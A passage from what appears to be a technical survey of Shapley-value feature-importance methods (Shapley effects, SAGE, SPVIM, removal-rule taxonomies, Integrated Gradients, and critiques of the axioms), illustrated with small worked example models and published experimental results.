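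Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value to solve this problem. Their game is

$$v(S) = R^2_S,$$

where $R^2_S$ comes from a regression on the features in S alone. Later papers call the scores Shapley Net Effects. In the three-feature regression from *Cooperative Games*, the first feature's score is the weighted sum 0.122/3 + 0.077/6 + 0.030/6 + 0.003/3, which is about 6% of the variation in the target.

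According to Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), they had reinvented an older method. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had proposed in a 1980 textbook entering the features into the regression in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. Other researchers proposed the same method under other names, and in 1992 Stufken noted that one of these proposals was equivalent to the Shapley value.

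Grömping also works out the shares for two features. Write a₁ and a₂ for the features' coefficients multiplied by their standard deviations, and ρ for their correlation. The regression explains a variance of a₁² + a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂, and the first feature's share of it is

$$a_1^2 + \rho\, a_1 a_2 + \tfrac12 \rho^2 (a_2^2 - a_1^2).$$

Each feature gets half of the term 2ρa₁a₂, and the last term moves some credit from the stronger feature to the weaker one. Suppose model B is meant to predict x1, so it is always right. In the two-feature population, each feature has variance 0.24 and their correlation is 0.5. Regressing the target on both features gives x1 a coefficient of 1 and x2 a coefficient of 0, so a₁² is 0.24 and a₂ is 0. The variance shares are 0.21 and 0.03, and dividing by the target's variance, 0.24, gives R² shares of 0.875 and 0.125.

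Some statisticians think a feature x2 with a coefficient of zero should get no share. Grömping accepts this when the goal is prediction, but not when it is to understand causes. As with do-Shapley values, x2 deserves credit if it affects the target through x1, but not if x1 affects x2. The regression is the same in both cases, so Grömping sees the transfer of credit between correlated features as a precaution for when the analyst doesn't know which is true.

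PMVD, an alternative Feldman proposed in 2005, gives nothing to features with a zero coefficient. It averages over the orders but weights them unequally, with zero weight for any order that places a zero-coefficient feature before one with a non-zero coefficient. For model B, x1 therefore gets everything. The weights depend on the data, so PMVD does not satisfy additivity.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the variance of a model's output. They come from sensitivity analysis, in which scientists and engineers study how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's result. The statistician Art Owen proposed the game in 2014:

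$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[\,f(X) \mid X_S\,]\big).$$

This is the variance of the best guess at the output given only the inputs in S. With no inputs the guess is constant, so its variance is zero, and with all of them its variance equals the output's. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes the construction as the same as the one for R², but the model can be any function, and there is no target to predict.

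Owen proved that if the inputs are independent, the dividends they split equally in this game are the variance components from the analysis of variance.

Suppose the model is "x1 AND x2", where the inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. The variance of the output is 3/16. Each input explains 1/16 alone, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/16. The interaction is split equally between them, so each input's Shapley effect is 1.5/16.

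Sensitivity analysis already had two measures, called Sobol' indices. An input's main effect is the variance it explains alone, and its total effect also includes every interaction it takes part in. In the example, the main effects sum to 2/16 and the total effects to 4/16. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that the main effects never sum to more than the variance and the total effects never sum to less, which makes it hard to judge whether one input is more important than another. Each input's Shapley effect lies between that input's two indices, and the Shapley effects sum to exactly the variance.

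Eunhye Song and colleagues recommended Shapley effects for dependent inputs in 2016, and *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) explained why they are suitable. A rival method extends the analysis of variance to dependent inputs, but its assumptions fail even for correlated normal variables. It can also give an input negative importance, ranking it below an input that the model doesn't use. Shapley effects can't be negative, because knowing another input never reduces the variance explained by the best prediction of the output.

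For two inputs, Owen and Prieur derive a simple formula for the first input's share of the variance σ²:

$$\frac{\phi_1}{\sigma^2} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[f \mid x_1]) - \operatorname{Var}(E[f \mid x_2])}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For model B, knowing x1 explains all of the variance, 0.24. Knowing only x2 moves the best guess to 0.80 or 0.30, which explains 0.06. The share of x1 is therefore ½(1 + 0.18/0.24) = 0.875, so the Shapley effects are 0.21 and 0.03. Owen and Prieur have a similar example in which the model returns x1 and both inputs are normal with a variance of 1. There x2 gets ρ²/2, which is also 0.125 when the correlation is 0.5. (The paper prints zeros where the variances should be.)

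Some combinations of inputs may be impossible. Owen and Prieur imagine a model that predicts a sea turtle's weight from two inputs, whether the turtle is male and whether it is bearing eggs. Marginal removal would run the model on egg-bearing males. Shapley effects use conditional removal, so they average only over combinations that can occur.

### SAGE

A Shapley effect shows how much an input moves the output, but not whether it makes the predictions better. SAGE, or Shapley additive global importance, measures each feature's contribution to accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define its game as the fall in expected loss when the features in S become known:

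$$v(S) = E\big[\ell(f_\emptyset, Y)\big] - E\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big], \qquad f_S(x_S) = E[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,].$$

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error, Y is the correct answer, and $f_\emptyset$ is the model's average prediction.

For model B with x1 as the target, always predicting the average, 0.60, gives a mean squared error of 0.24. Knowing x1 reduces the error to 0. Knowing only x2 changes the prediction to 0.80 or 0.30 and reduces the error to 0.18. So v is 0.24 for x1, 0.06 for x2 and 0.24 for both, and the SAGE scores are 0.21 and 0.03. With marginal removal, knowing x2 leaves the prediction at 0.60, so the scores are 0.24 and 0.

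Covert and colleagues chose conditional removal for the definition partly because it makes $f_S$ as close to $f$, on average, as any function of the features in $S$ can be. Another removal rule could exaggerate how much the predictions worsen when a feature is removed. But in practice they use marginal removal, because the marginal distribution is much easier to sample from.

Each axiom implies something about predictive power, sometimes depending on the removal rule:

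- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total improvement over always predicting the average. This total is the same under both rules.
- Symmetry: under conditional removal, two features that determine each other get equal scores. Under marginal removal they may not, because the model may use only one of them.
- Null player: under conditional removal, a feature scores zero if it never provides extra information about the model's output, whichever other features are known. Under marginal removal, it is enough that the model ignores the feature. Covert and colleagues warn that race could then score zero in a model that depends on ZIP code.
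- Strong monotonicity: suppose a feature adds at least as much predictive power for one target as for another, whichever other features are known. Its score for the first target is then at least as high.
- Additivity: the scores for a whole data set are the averages of the scores for its individual cases.

The last property connects SAGE to LossSHAP, which divides the loss on a single case. For model B with conditional removal, the LossSHAP scores are:

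| Case (x1, x2) | Share of population | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.48 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| (1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.325 | −0.165 |
| (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.500 | −0.140 |
| (0, 0) | 0.28 | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.21** | **0.03** |

The features differ in 24% of cases, and knowing x2 then moves the prediction away from the correct answer. Knowing x2 helps in the other 76%, so x2's average score is positive.

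Another common global score is the average absolute SHAP value. It does not use the correct answers, so it would be the same for model B whatever the target was.

### How SAGE samples

The obvious way to calculate SAGE scores is to explain every case with LossSHAP and average the results. Covert and colleagues use a faster algorithm, which repeats these steps n times:

1. Draw a random case with its correct answer, and a random order of the features. Start with the average prediction and calculate its loss.
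2. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the features that are still absent m times, run the model on each of the m inputs, and average the outputs.
3. Calculate the loss of this averaged prediction. Credit the feature just revealed with the fall in loss since the previous step.
4. Continue until all the features are known.

Each feature's score is its average credit over the n repetitions. Covert and colleagues prove that the scores converge to the correct values as n and m grow without limit, provided the absent features are drawn from the right conditional distribution.

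A small m causes a bias, because random variation in the averaged prediction adds to the loss. With squared loss and independent draws, the expected loss rises by the variance of the outputs divided by m. If marginal removal fills in x1 for model B only once when only x2 is known, the prediction is a random 0 or 1. The expected loss is then 0.48 instead of 0.24, so knowing x2 would appear to double the error.

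The variance of the scores falls in proportion to 1/n, so the algorithm can give confidence intervals as it runs. It uses the stopping rule Covert and Lee suggested for KernelSHAP.

Averaging LossSHAP explanations took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations as SAGE to reach the same scores. That approach requires an accurate explanation of every case before averaging, whereas SAGE takes one rough sample from each case it draws, and the errors average out. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that less accurate local explanations would have narrowed the gap, but those explanations would have been of little use by themselves.

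### The SAGE experiments

Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with simpler global scores on five data sets, ranging from 12 features for bicycle rentals to 784 pixels for handwritten digits. These scores included permutation tests, which shuffle one feature's values across cases and measure how much the loss rises, and feature ablation, which retrains the model without one feature. They also included univariate scores, which measure how well each feature predicts the target alone.

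An ideal set of scores would let a user estimate how useful a group of features is by adding up their scores. To test this, they drew random subsets of the features (5,000 for most data sets and 1,500 for the digits), retrained a model on each subset, and correlated its performance with the sum of the scores:

| | Bank marketing | Bicycle rental | Credit quality | Breast cancer | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
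| Permutation test | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Feature ablation | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |
| Univariate | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |

Feature ablation did badly on three of the data sets. When many features overlap, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so the scores are mostly noise. However, the results are weak evidence for SAGE over the permutation test, which takes much less computation. SAGE's lead over it was never more than 0.003, and on credit quality SAGE was very slightly behind. No method did well on the digits, where the usefulness of a group of pixels is far from the sum of the pixels' individual contributions.

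SAGE did better at choosing features. Models retrained on the digit pixels with the highest SAGE scores were more accurate than models retrained on pixels chosen by other methods. Univariate scores were best at finding useless pixels, but SAGE was also good at this, and most of the other methods failed. In a model that classified breast cancer subtypes from 50 genes, the genes with the highest SAGE scores had known links to the disease.

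The last experiment tested whether SAGE can find faults in the data. A model trained on bank marketing data had a loss of 0.204 on new cases, compared with 0.361 for always predicting the base rate. Covert and colleagues then corrupted one feature at a time. Moving every month forward by one raised the loss to 0.300, and recording the length of calls in seconds instead of minutes raised it to 0.870, far worse than the base rate. Comparing SAGE scores before and after each change identified the corrupted feature. Shapley effects would be less suitable for this, because they don't show whether a feature improves or worsens the predictions.

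### SPVIM

SAGE measures feature importance for one trained model. Someone deciding which data to collect, such as a hospital choosing measurements to predict patients' outcomes, needs to know how useful a feature could be to any model. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, call this population importance and distinguish it from algorithmic importance, which is a feature's importance to a fitted model.

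Their measure is the Shapley population variable importance measure, or SPVIM. Its game gives each subset of features the performance of the best possible predictor that uses only those features:

$$v(S) = \max_{g \text{ uses only } S} V(g).$$

V can be one of several performance measures, including R², accuracy and the AUC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The definition doesn't involve a trained model, so the SPVIM scores don't depend on one. For the target x1 in the two-feature population, the best predictor from x1 alone has an R² of 1, and the best predictor from x2 alone has an R² of 0.25. The SPVIM scores are 0.875 for x1 and 0.125 for x2.

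Earlier measures of population importance compared the best predictor using all the features with the best predictor using all but one. They gave almost no importance to either of two highly correlated features, just as removing one input at a time gave none to either input of "1 OR 1". SPVIM gives two identical features equal scores, which are positive if the features are useful. The true scores are never negative, because the best predictor can always ignore an extra feature.

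### Estimating SPVIM

Nobody knows the best predictor for each subset, so Williamson and Feng train a model to approximate it. This is the retraining that IME used in 2009, but they avoid training a model for every subset:

1. Draw random subsets with KernelSHAP's weights. The number of draws, m, is a fixed multiple of the number of observations, n.
2. Train a model on each subset drawn, and on the full set. Measure each model's performance on data that it did not see in training.
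3. Fit KernelSHAP's regression to the results, with its usual constraints.

The error in the scores has two sources: the limited number of observations and the limited number of subsets. Williamson and Feng prove that in large samples the scores are approximately normal, with variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{n}{m}\,\sigma^2_{\text{subsets}}\right).$$

Drawing more subsets reduces only the second term. Once that term is small, further draws barely reduce the total error, because the error from the data remains, so m only needs to grow in proportion to n. The formula also gives confidence intervals that account for both kinds of error. SAGE's intervals account for the error from sampling but take the trained model as given.

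The theorem requires the trained models to approach the best predictors fast enough as the data grow. If the chosen type of model can't represent the best predictor, the intervals can be narrow and still miss the true score.

Using the usual standard error to test whether a feature has any importance would produce too many false discoveries. Zero is the lowest value a true score can take, and there the error from the data vanishes from the standard error formula. Williamson and Feng solve this by splitting the data. They estimate the feature's score plus the performance with no features on one part, estimate the performance with no features on the other, and test whether the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. Each estimate has its own random error, so the standard error of the difference no longer shrinks to zero too quickly.

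### The simulations and the intensive care data

In the simulations, the target depended on three of 200 features. Four others were correlated with one of those three, and the other 193 were noise. The three features that determined the target had true scores of about 0.19, 0.29 and 0.23. Among the four correlated features, the one with the strongest correlation, 0.7, had a true score of 0.04.

Williamson and Feng generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sizes, from 500 to 4,000 observations. As the data sets grew, the proportion of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true score rose to 95%. The test had the intended rate of false positives for a noise feature and almost always detected the three important features, but it often missed features linked only indirectly to the outcome. The models were boosted trees, which may not meet the theorem's condition on how fast they improve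 with more data, so the method seems to work even when that condition is not fully met.

SPVIM estimates also ranked the features more accurately than average absolute SHAP values did. But accuracy here meant agreement with the true SPVIM scores, which SHAP values are not designed to estimate.

The clinical example used 4,000 intensive care records and 37 features to predict deaths in hospital, with the AUC as the measure of performance. Williamson and Feng ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. In both, the most important feature was a summary of the patient's scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. It was the average score for the trees and the highest score for the networks, and the confidence intervals were wide.

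They then measured how well the two analyses' feature rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.71 for SPVIM, 0.37 for average absolute SHAP values and 0.39 for LIME. They conclude that SHAP and LIME are poor substitutes for a measure of population importance. This is fair, but the low agreement does not show that the SHAP values were wrong, because the trees and the networks were different models and may have relied on different features. For instance, the three summaries of the coma scale are highly correlated, so one model could use the average and another the maximum with little effect on accuracy.

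Each SPVIM analysis took two hours, compared with a few minutes for TreeSHAP and about 20 hours for KernelSHAP. SPVIM was this fast because it trained models on only 119 different subsets. Williamson and Feng say that few are necessary because the sampling favours very small and very large subsets, but the weights they give don't favour them that strongly. Their algorithm requires one draw per observation. With 37 features, 4,000 draws would produce close to 3,000 different subsets, so the analysis must have used far fewer draws than required or a different sampling distribution. In either case, the theorem's guarantee may not apply to the published intervals.

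### When the methods agree

For model B, Shapley effects and SAGE with conditional removal both give 0.21 and 0.03, and SPVIM gives the same scores divided by 0.24. They agree because model B is the best possible predictor of its target and the loss is the squared error. The best predictor under squared loss is f(x) = E[Y | x]. Averaging it over the absent features gives E[Y | X_S], which is also the best predictor for someone who knows only the features in S. SAGE's restricted model and SPVIM's best predictor are therefore the same function. Its expected error is E[Var(Y | X_S)], so

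$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) - E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_S)] = \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid X_S]) = \operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_S]).$$

The last expression is the game for Shapley effects. Dividing by Var(Y) puts it on the R² scale and gives the game for SPVIM.

Shapley Net Effects agree with SPVIM on the R² scale if the best predictor for every subset is linear, as it is here. Otherwise, they can differ completely. If the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1, a linear regression explains none of the target's variance, so both Net Effects are zero. The best predictor using both flips is always right, so SPVIM gives each flip a score of one half.

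A different loss can change the shares even for a perfect model. Covert and colleagues show that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, v(S) for the best predictor is the mutual information between the target and the features in S, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the target. For model B the scores are then 0.878 and 0.093 bits, so the share of x2 falls from 12.5% to 9.5%.

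With a poor model, the methods no longer agree. Keep x1 as the target, but suppose the model returns x2:

| Scores of x1, x2 when the target is x1 | Model returns x1 | Model returns x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley effects | 0.21, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.21 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.21, 0.03 | 0.09, −0.09 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 0.24, 0 | 0, 0 |
| SPVIM, R² scale | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.875, 0.125 |

The new model is wrong in 24% of cases, so its mean squared error is 0.24, the same as for always predicting 0.60. It has no predictive power for SAGE to divide, so both sets of SAGE scores add up to zero. The Shapley effects have swapped places, because x2 now determines the output. The SPVIM scores are the same as before, since they don't depend on the model.

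SAGE with conditional removal gives x1 a positive score even though the new model ignores it. When only x1 is known, the method averages the model's output over the likely values of x2. This gives 0.80 when x1 is 1 and 0.30 when x1 is 0, with an error of 0.06. Revealing x2 replaces these averages with the model's actual output and raises the error back to 0.24. x1 therefore gets credit because the averages are more accurate predictions than the model's own output.

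## 2020 to 2021: one classification for the whole family

By 2020 about ten methods applied the Shapley formula to features, each with its own notation. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that three choices specify each method: how to remove a feature, which quantity to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The same choices also specify many methods that don't use the Shapley formula, bringing the total to 26. The longer version, *Explaining by Removing*, added proofs and experiments.

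### The three choices

The first choice is how to extend the model f to accept incomplete inputs. $f_S(x_S)$ denotes the extended model's output when only the features in S are known. Covert and colleagues require this output to equal f(x) when all the features are known and not to depend on the values of absent features.

Some popular methods fail the second requirement. Blurring part of an image, for example, leaves large objects such as mountains visible. For tabular data, LIME replaces the value of a removed categorical feature with a different one, so it flips a feature that can only be 0 or 1. With both features of model B "removed", the output would be 0 if x1 was 1 and 1 if x1 was 0, which reveals x1.

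The second choice, the quantity to divide, turns these outputs into a game v. The third choice, the summary, reduces the game's 2ⁿ values to one score per feature, and any summary can be used with any game. Eight of the methods return a list of influential features instead of scores, so the Shapley axioms don't apply to them directly.

Covert and colleagues also offer a new argument for conditional removal. Suppose the model outputs the probability of a label, and $f_S(x_S)$ is meant to be the probability given only the features in S. The laws of probability then require

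$$P(Y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} P(Y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\,P(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S).$$

The first factor is the model's output and the second is the conditional distribution of the absent features, so the sum is conditional removal.

Marginal removal can break these laws. In model A, it gives 0.72 when no features are known. Once x1 is known, it gives 1 for the 60% of cases with x1 = 1 and 0.60 for the other 40%, an average of 0.84. Probabilities would have to average 0.72. Conditional removal gives 1 and 0.30, which average 0.72. This argument doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know how the program uses its inputs, and Covert and colleagues accept that other rules may suit that purpose better.

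### The Shapley methods in one table

For methods that explain a single case, the scores below are for the case (1, 1). For methods that need correct answers, we use the model's own outputs as the answers and squared error as the loss. We assume that retrained models learn the true frequencies.

| Method | Removal rule | Quantity divided | Model A: x1, x2 | Model B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
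| IME, 2009 | Retraining | Prediction | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| IME, 2010 | All combinations equally | Prediction | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.50, 0 |
| QII | Marginal | Prediction | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.40, 0 |
| SHAP | Conditional | Prediction | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | Prediction | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.40, 0 |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Tree's own branches | Prediction | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.40, 0 or 0.30, 0.10 |
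| LossSHAP | Conditional | Error on one case | 0.039, 0.039 | 0.100, 0.060 |
| Shapley Net Effects | Retraining, linear models | R² | 0.389, 0.389 | 0.875, 0.125 |
| Shapley effects | Conditional | Variance of output | 0.101, 0.101 | 0.21, 0.03 |
| SAGE | Conditional | Error over data set | 0.101, 0.101 | 0.21, 0.03 |
| SPVIM | Retraining | R² | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.875, 0.125 |

The QII row lists marginal removal, which corrects Covert and colleagues' description of QII as using separate draws. With this correction, QII and KernelSHAP make the same three choices when they explain a single prediction and differ only in how they estimate the scores. Covert and colleagues found IME's 2010 paper ambiguous about its removal rule. They chose equal weights for all values, which agrees with the paper's formula.

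The first six methods all divide a prediction and differ only in the removal rule. Their scores are in the same units, so any difference between them comes from that rule or from estimation error. The totals they divide can still differ. For model B, IME's 2010 version divides 0.50 instead of 0.40 because it starts from an average over equally weighted inputs.

SHAP, LossSHAP, SAGE and Shapley effects all remove features conditionally, but they divide different quantities among them. For x1 in model B, SHAP's 0.30 is a change in the prediction, while SAGE's 0.21 is a reduction in squared error, so the two values can't be meaningfully compared. Shapley effects and SAGE have identical rows only because this example uses the model's own outputs as the correct answers.

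SAGE and SPVIM can be compared after a change of scale. Dividing SAGE's 0.1008 by the variance of Model A's output, 0.2016, gives SPVIM's 0.50. Shapley Net Effects use the same scale as SPVIM but allow only linear models. A linear regression explains seven ninths of the variance of "x1 OR x2", so each feature gets half of that, 0.389.

### Other ways to summarise the game

Other methods keep the first two choices and replace the Shapley formula. Leave-one-out scores a feature by v(N) − v(N without i). Single-feature inclusion scores it by v(i) − v(∅). RISE, a method for explaining image classifiers, hides random sets of pixels and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. If an absent feature counts as 0, these methods give the following scores for (1, 1):

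| Summary | x1 OR x2 | x1 AND x2 | x1 only | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | none |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | efficiency |
| Single-feature inclusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | efficiency |
| RISE | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | efficiency, null player |

Leave-one-out misses features that duplicate each other, and single-feature inclusion misses features that work only together.

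Permutation importance is leave-one-out with marginal removal, applied to the error over a data set. For model A, removing either feature raises the squared error from 0 to 0.12. The two scores add up to 0.24, which exceeds the total of 0.202 to be divided between the features. A permutation test that fills in one shuffled value, instead of averaging the output over many, would give each feature a score of 0.216.

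RISE gives credit to x2 even when the model returns only x1. To see why, write $\bar v$ for the average value of all coalitions and βᵢ for the Banzhaf value of feature i. If each feature is visible half the time, as in RISE's experiments, then

$$E[\,v(S) \mid i \in S\,] = \bar v + \tfrac12 \beta_i .$$

Every score contains the same constant, so RISE ranks features in the same order as the Banzhaf value. But a feature that the model ignores scores $\bar v$ (0.5 in this example) instead of zero.

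LIME fits a weighted linear model to the game, and the weights determine which axioms hold. Covert and colleagues prove that weighting all coalitions equally gives the Banzhaf value. Weighting only coalitions missing at most one feature gives leave-one-out, and weighting only those with at most one feature gives single-feature inclusion. Weighting by the Shapley kernel gives the Shapley value.

With LIME's usual weights, which favour coalitions close to the full set, both efficiency and the null player axiom can fail. In an extreme case, where the empty coalition has no weight and all the others have equal weight, the best fit for "x1 AND x2" gives 0.625 to each of x1 and x2, and 0.125 to a third feature that the model ignores. LIME also often adds a penalty that sets small scores to zero, which breaks additivity. A feature's effect may be small enough to be set to zero in each of two games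 but not in their sum. Symmetry holds as long as the weights depend only on the size of the coalition and the penalty treats all features alike.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients changes features gradually instead of removing them, so it falls outside the classification. With a baseline b, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

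Sarpong and Commey identify this formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule, which extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities. We can see the connection by cutting each feature's change into many tiny pieces and adding all the pieces in random order. When we have added a fraction α of all the pieces, we have also added very nearly a fraction α of each feature's pieces. The inputs therefore move along a straight line from b to x.

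The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), because the sum of the integrands is the rate at which f changes along the line. Any path between the two points gives the same total, but the individual scores depend on the path. A path that moves one feature at a time gives the marginal contributions for one order of joining. Averaging the scores over all such paths gives Baseline Shapley.

Baseline Shapley uses only inputs in which each feature has either its baseline or its actual value, while Integrated Gradients uses the values in between. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the models x1x2 and x1²x2 give the same output at all four points that Baseline Shapley uses, so it assigns one half to each feature in both models. Integrated Gradients also assigns one half to each feature for x1x2, but for x1²x2 it assigns two thirds to x1 and one third to x2. Integrated Gradients needs a model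 with useful gradients, which decision trees lack.

Its axioms include four of the model-level requirements that Sundararajan and Najmi imposed: efficiency, dummy, linearity and symmetry. There are two more:

- Sensitivity: if the case and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

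Baseline Shapley also satisfies these conditions, so they can single out Integrated Gradients only within a narrower class, such as methods that use a single path. Sarpong and Commey note that every uniqueness result for Integrated Gradients restricts the class of methods in advance.

### Which choice matters most?

Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations of the three choices, 68 of them new. They explained predictions of income from census data, a digit classifier's errors on single images, and the error of a breast cancer classifier over a whole data set. They approximated conditional removal with a surrogate model trained on incomplete inputs. Each data set had only one quantity to explain, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the second choice.

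The comparison on the census data used the average distance between different methods' scores for 256 people. Among the summaries, RISE's was by far the most different, as expected from the constant it adds to every score. Among the removal rules, using fixed default values and weighting all values equally gave scores noticeably different from the rest. Drawing absent features together or separately made almost no difference, which suggests that correlations between features had little effect on this model's outputs.

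On the digits, they tested how well the scores identified important pixels. They deleted the pixels from 100 images, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the average loss as more pixels disappeared. A higher loss means that the scores found pixels the model needed. But the test itself needs a removal rule, and they tried three: setting deleted pixels to zero, using the surrogate, and using a new model trained on images with missing pixels. The results for the Shapley value were:

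| Removal rule behind the scores | Test sets pixels to zero | Test uses surrogate | Test uses new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (zeros) | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| All values equally | 5.003 | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Separate draws | 5.611 | 0.888 | 1.060 |
| Marginal | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Conditional (surrogate) | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

Baseline removal is the best rule in the first test and the worst in the other two, while conditional removal does the reverse. Each rule does best when the test removes pixels the same way the explanation does. The third test is the least obviously biased, but Covert and colleagues acknowledge that it still favours conditional removal and measures how informative the pixels are rather than how the original model uses them.

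Averaging the published results gives a rough comparison of how much the removal rule and the summary matter. Averaged over the five summaries, the gap between the best and worst removal rules was 4.9 in the first test, 1.0 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Averaged over the removal rules, the gap between the best and worst summaries was 2.6, 0.9 and 1.1. The removal rule therefore mattered more than the summary in the first test, which set pixels to zero, and the two mattered about equally in the other tests.

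They also interact. With conditional removal, leave-one-out scored only 0.426 in the second test, while the Shapley value scored 3.151. Removing one pixel barely changes the output because its neighbours contain nearly the same information.

Some of the variation among summaries may be sampling error. If Covert and colleagues hid pixels with probability one half, as RISE does, then RISE's summary and the Banzhaf value should rank the pixels identically. But with conditional removal, RISE's summary scored 1.716 in the second test and the Banzhaf value scored 0.864.

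The removal rule affects which pixels can receive credit. The gap at the top of a handwritten 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but the pixels in the gap are already zero. They can't receive credit if removing a pixel means setting it to zero, but they do under conditional removal.

### The 2026 taxonomy

Sarpong and Commey classify local methods by five choices: the value function (the game), the reference input, the path, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the conservation rule, which governs how a network passes credit back from layer to layer. The classification covers Integrated Gradients and methods such as DeepLIFT. It excludes global attribution, except for SAGE, which it includes as a boundary case. It has no separate entry for the summary, the step that turns the game's values into feature scores, although leave-one-out and Baseline Shapley can share a reference input and still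 give different scores because they summarize differently.

They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and distribution of perturbed inputs. This rule works well for "x1 OR x2", where leave-one-out and the Shapley value summarise the same game and the gap between their scores shows that the features duplicate each other. In general, though, the rule is slightly too strict. In model B, x2 scores 0 under marginal removal and 0.10 under conditional removal. Together, these scores suggest that the model ignores x2 but uses something correlated with it.

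Sarpong and Commey also provide a table of which methods satisfy which axioms. It lists exact Shapley values and TreeSHAP as always satisfying implementation invariance and always giving zero to any feature that the model doesn't depend on. But conditional removal breaks the second property, and path-dependent TreeSHAP can break both. Interventional TreeSHAP satisfies both, so the table needs to specify the removal rule for these entries.

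## 2020 to 2026: objections to the axioms as a basis for explanation

Critics who disputed removal rules and quantities mostly accepted the Shapley formula. From 2020, other critics asked whether its axioms justify treating the scores as explanations. Some of their objections concern a particular axiom, while others actually concern the game or a use of the scores that no axiom supports.

### Additivity and interactions

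In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that the sum of two games has no clear meaning for explanations. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. They find it reasonable to add the games of two models only when the models are sums of separate effects.

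Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is absent, the average output is 0, so only the full coalition can have a nonzero value, and all the features get equal shares of it. With two features at 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each feature scores 50. But raising the first feature by 1 would add 100 to the output, while raising the second by 1 would add only 1, so the scores don't show which change would matter more.

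The example is correct, but its equal shares follow from efficiency and symmetry without additivity, because all players are interchangeable when only the full coalition has any value. Dropping additivity would also make attributions worse in other cases. Kumar and colleagues consider a rule without it that splits the total equally among non-null players. In a linear model with independent features, this rule gives the same score to every feature that has any effect, regardless of the size of its coefficient. They accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores in such models.

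There are also two replies to the general complaint. First, people do add models together, and additivity lets TreeSHAP combine the scores of the trees in a random forest. Second, anyone who finds the additivity axiom meaningless can get the same formula from Young's theorem, which doesn't use it.

The objection about interactions is harder to answer. Both features would also score 50 if each had added 50 by itself. No rule that returns one number per feature can distinguish the two cases in general, because it compresses 2ⁿ coalition values into n scores. One remedy is to report the dividends of pairs as well. In the example, the single dividends are 0 and the pair's dividend is 100, so neither feature adds anything without the other. With 100 features, however, there are 4,950 pairs to report.

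### Which contrast does the user want?

Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP implicitly contrasts the prediction with the average output, which may be a value that no case could have. For example, Model A returns only 0 or 1, but its average output is 0.72.

They take an example from Lipton's 1990 work on explanation. Either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow longer than normal, but only at certain temperatures. If a beetle has both mutations and grew up at such a temperature, Lipton thought the temperature explains its long wings better than either mutation does, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. If an absent feature counts as 0, this is Shapley's glove game again, with the temperature as the left glove, so the temperature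 scores 2/3 and each mutation scores 1/6.

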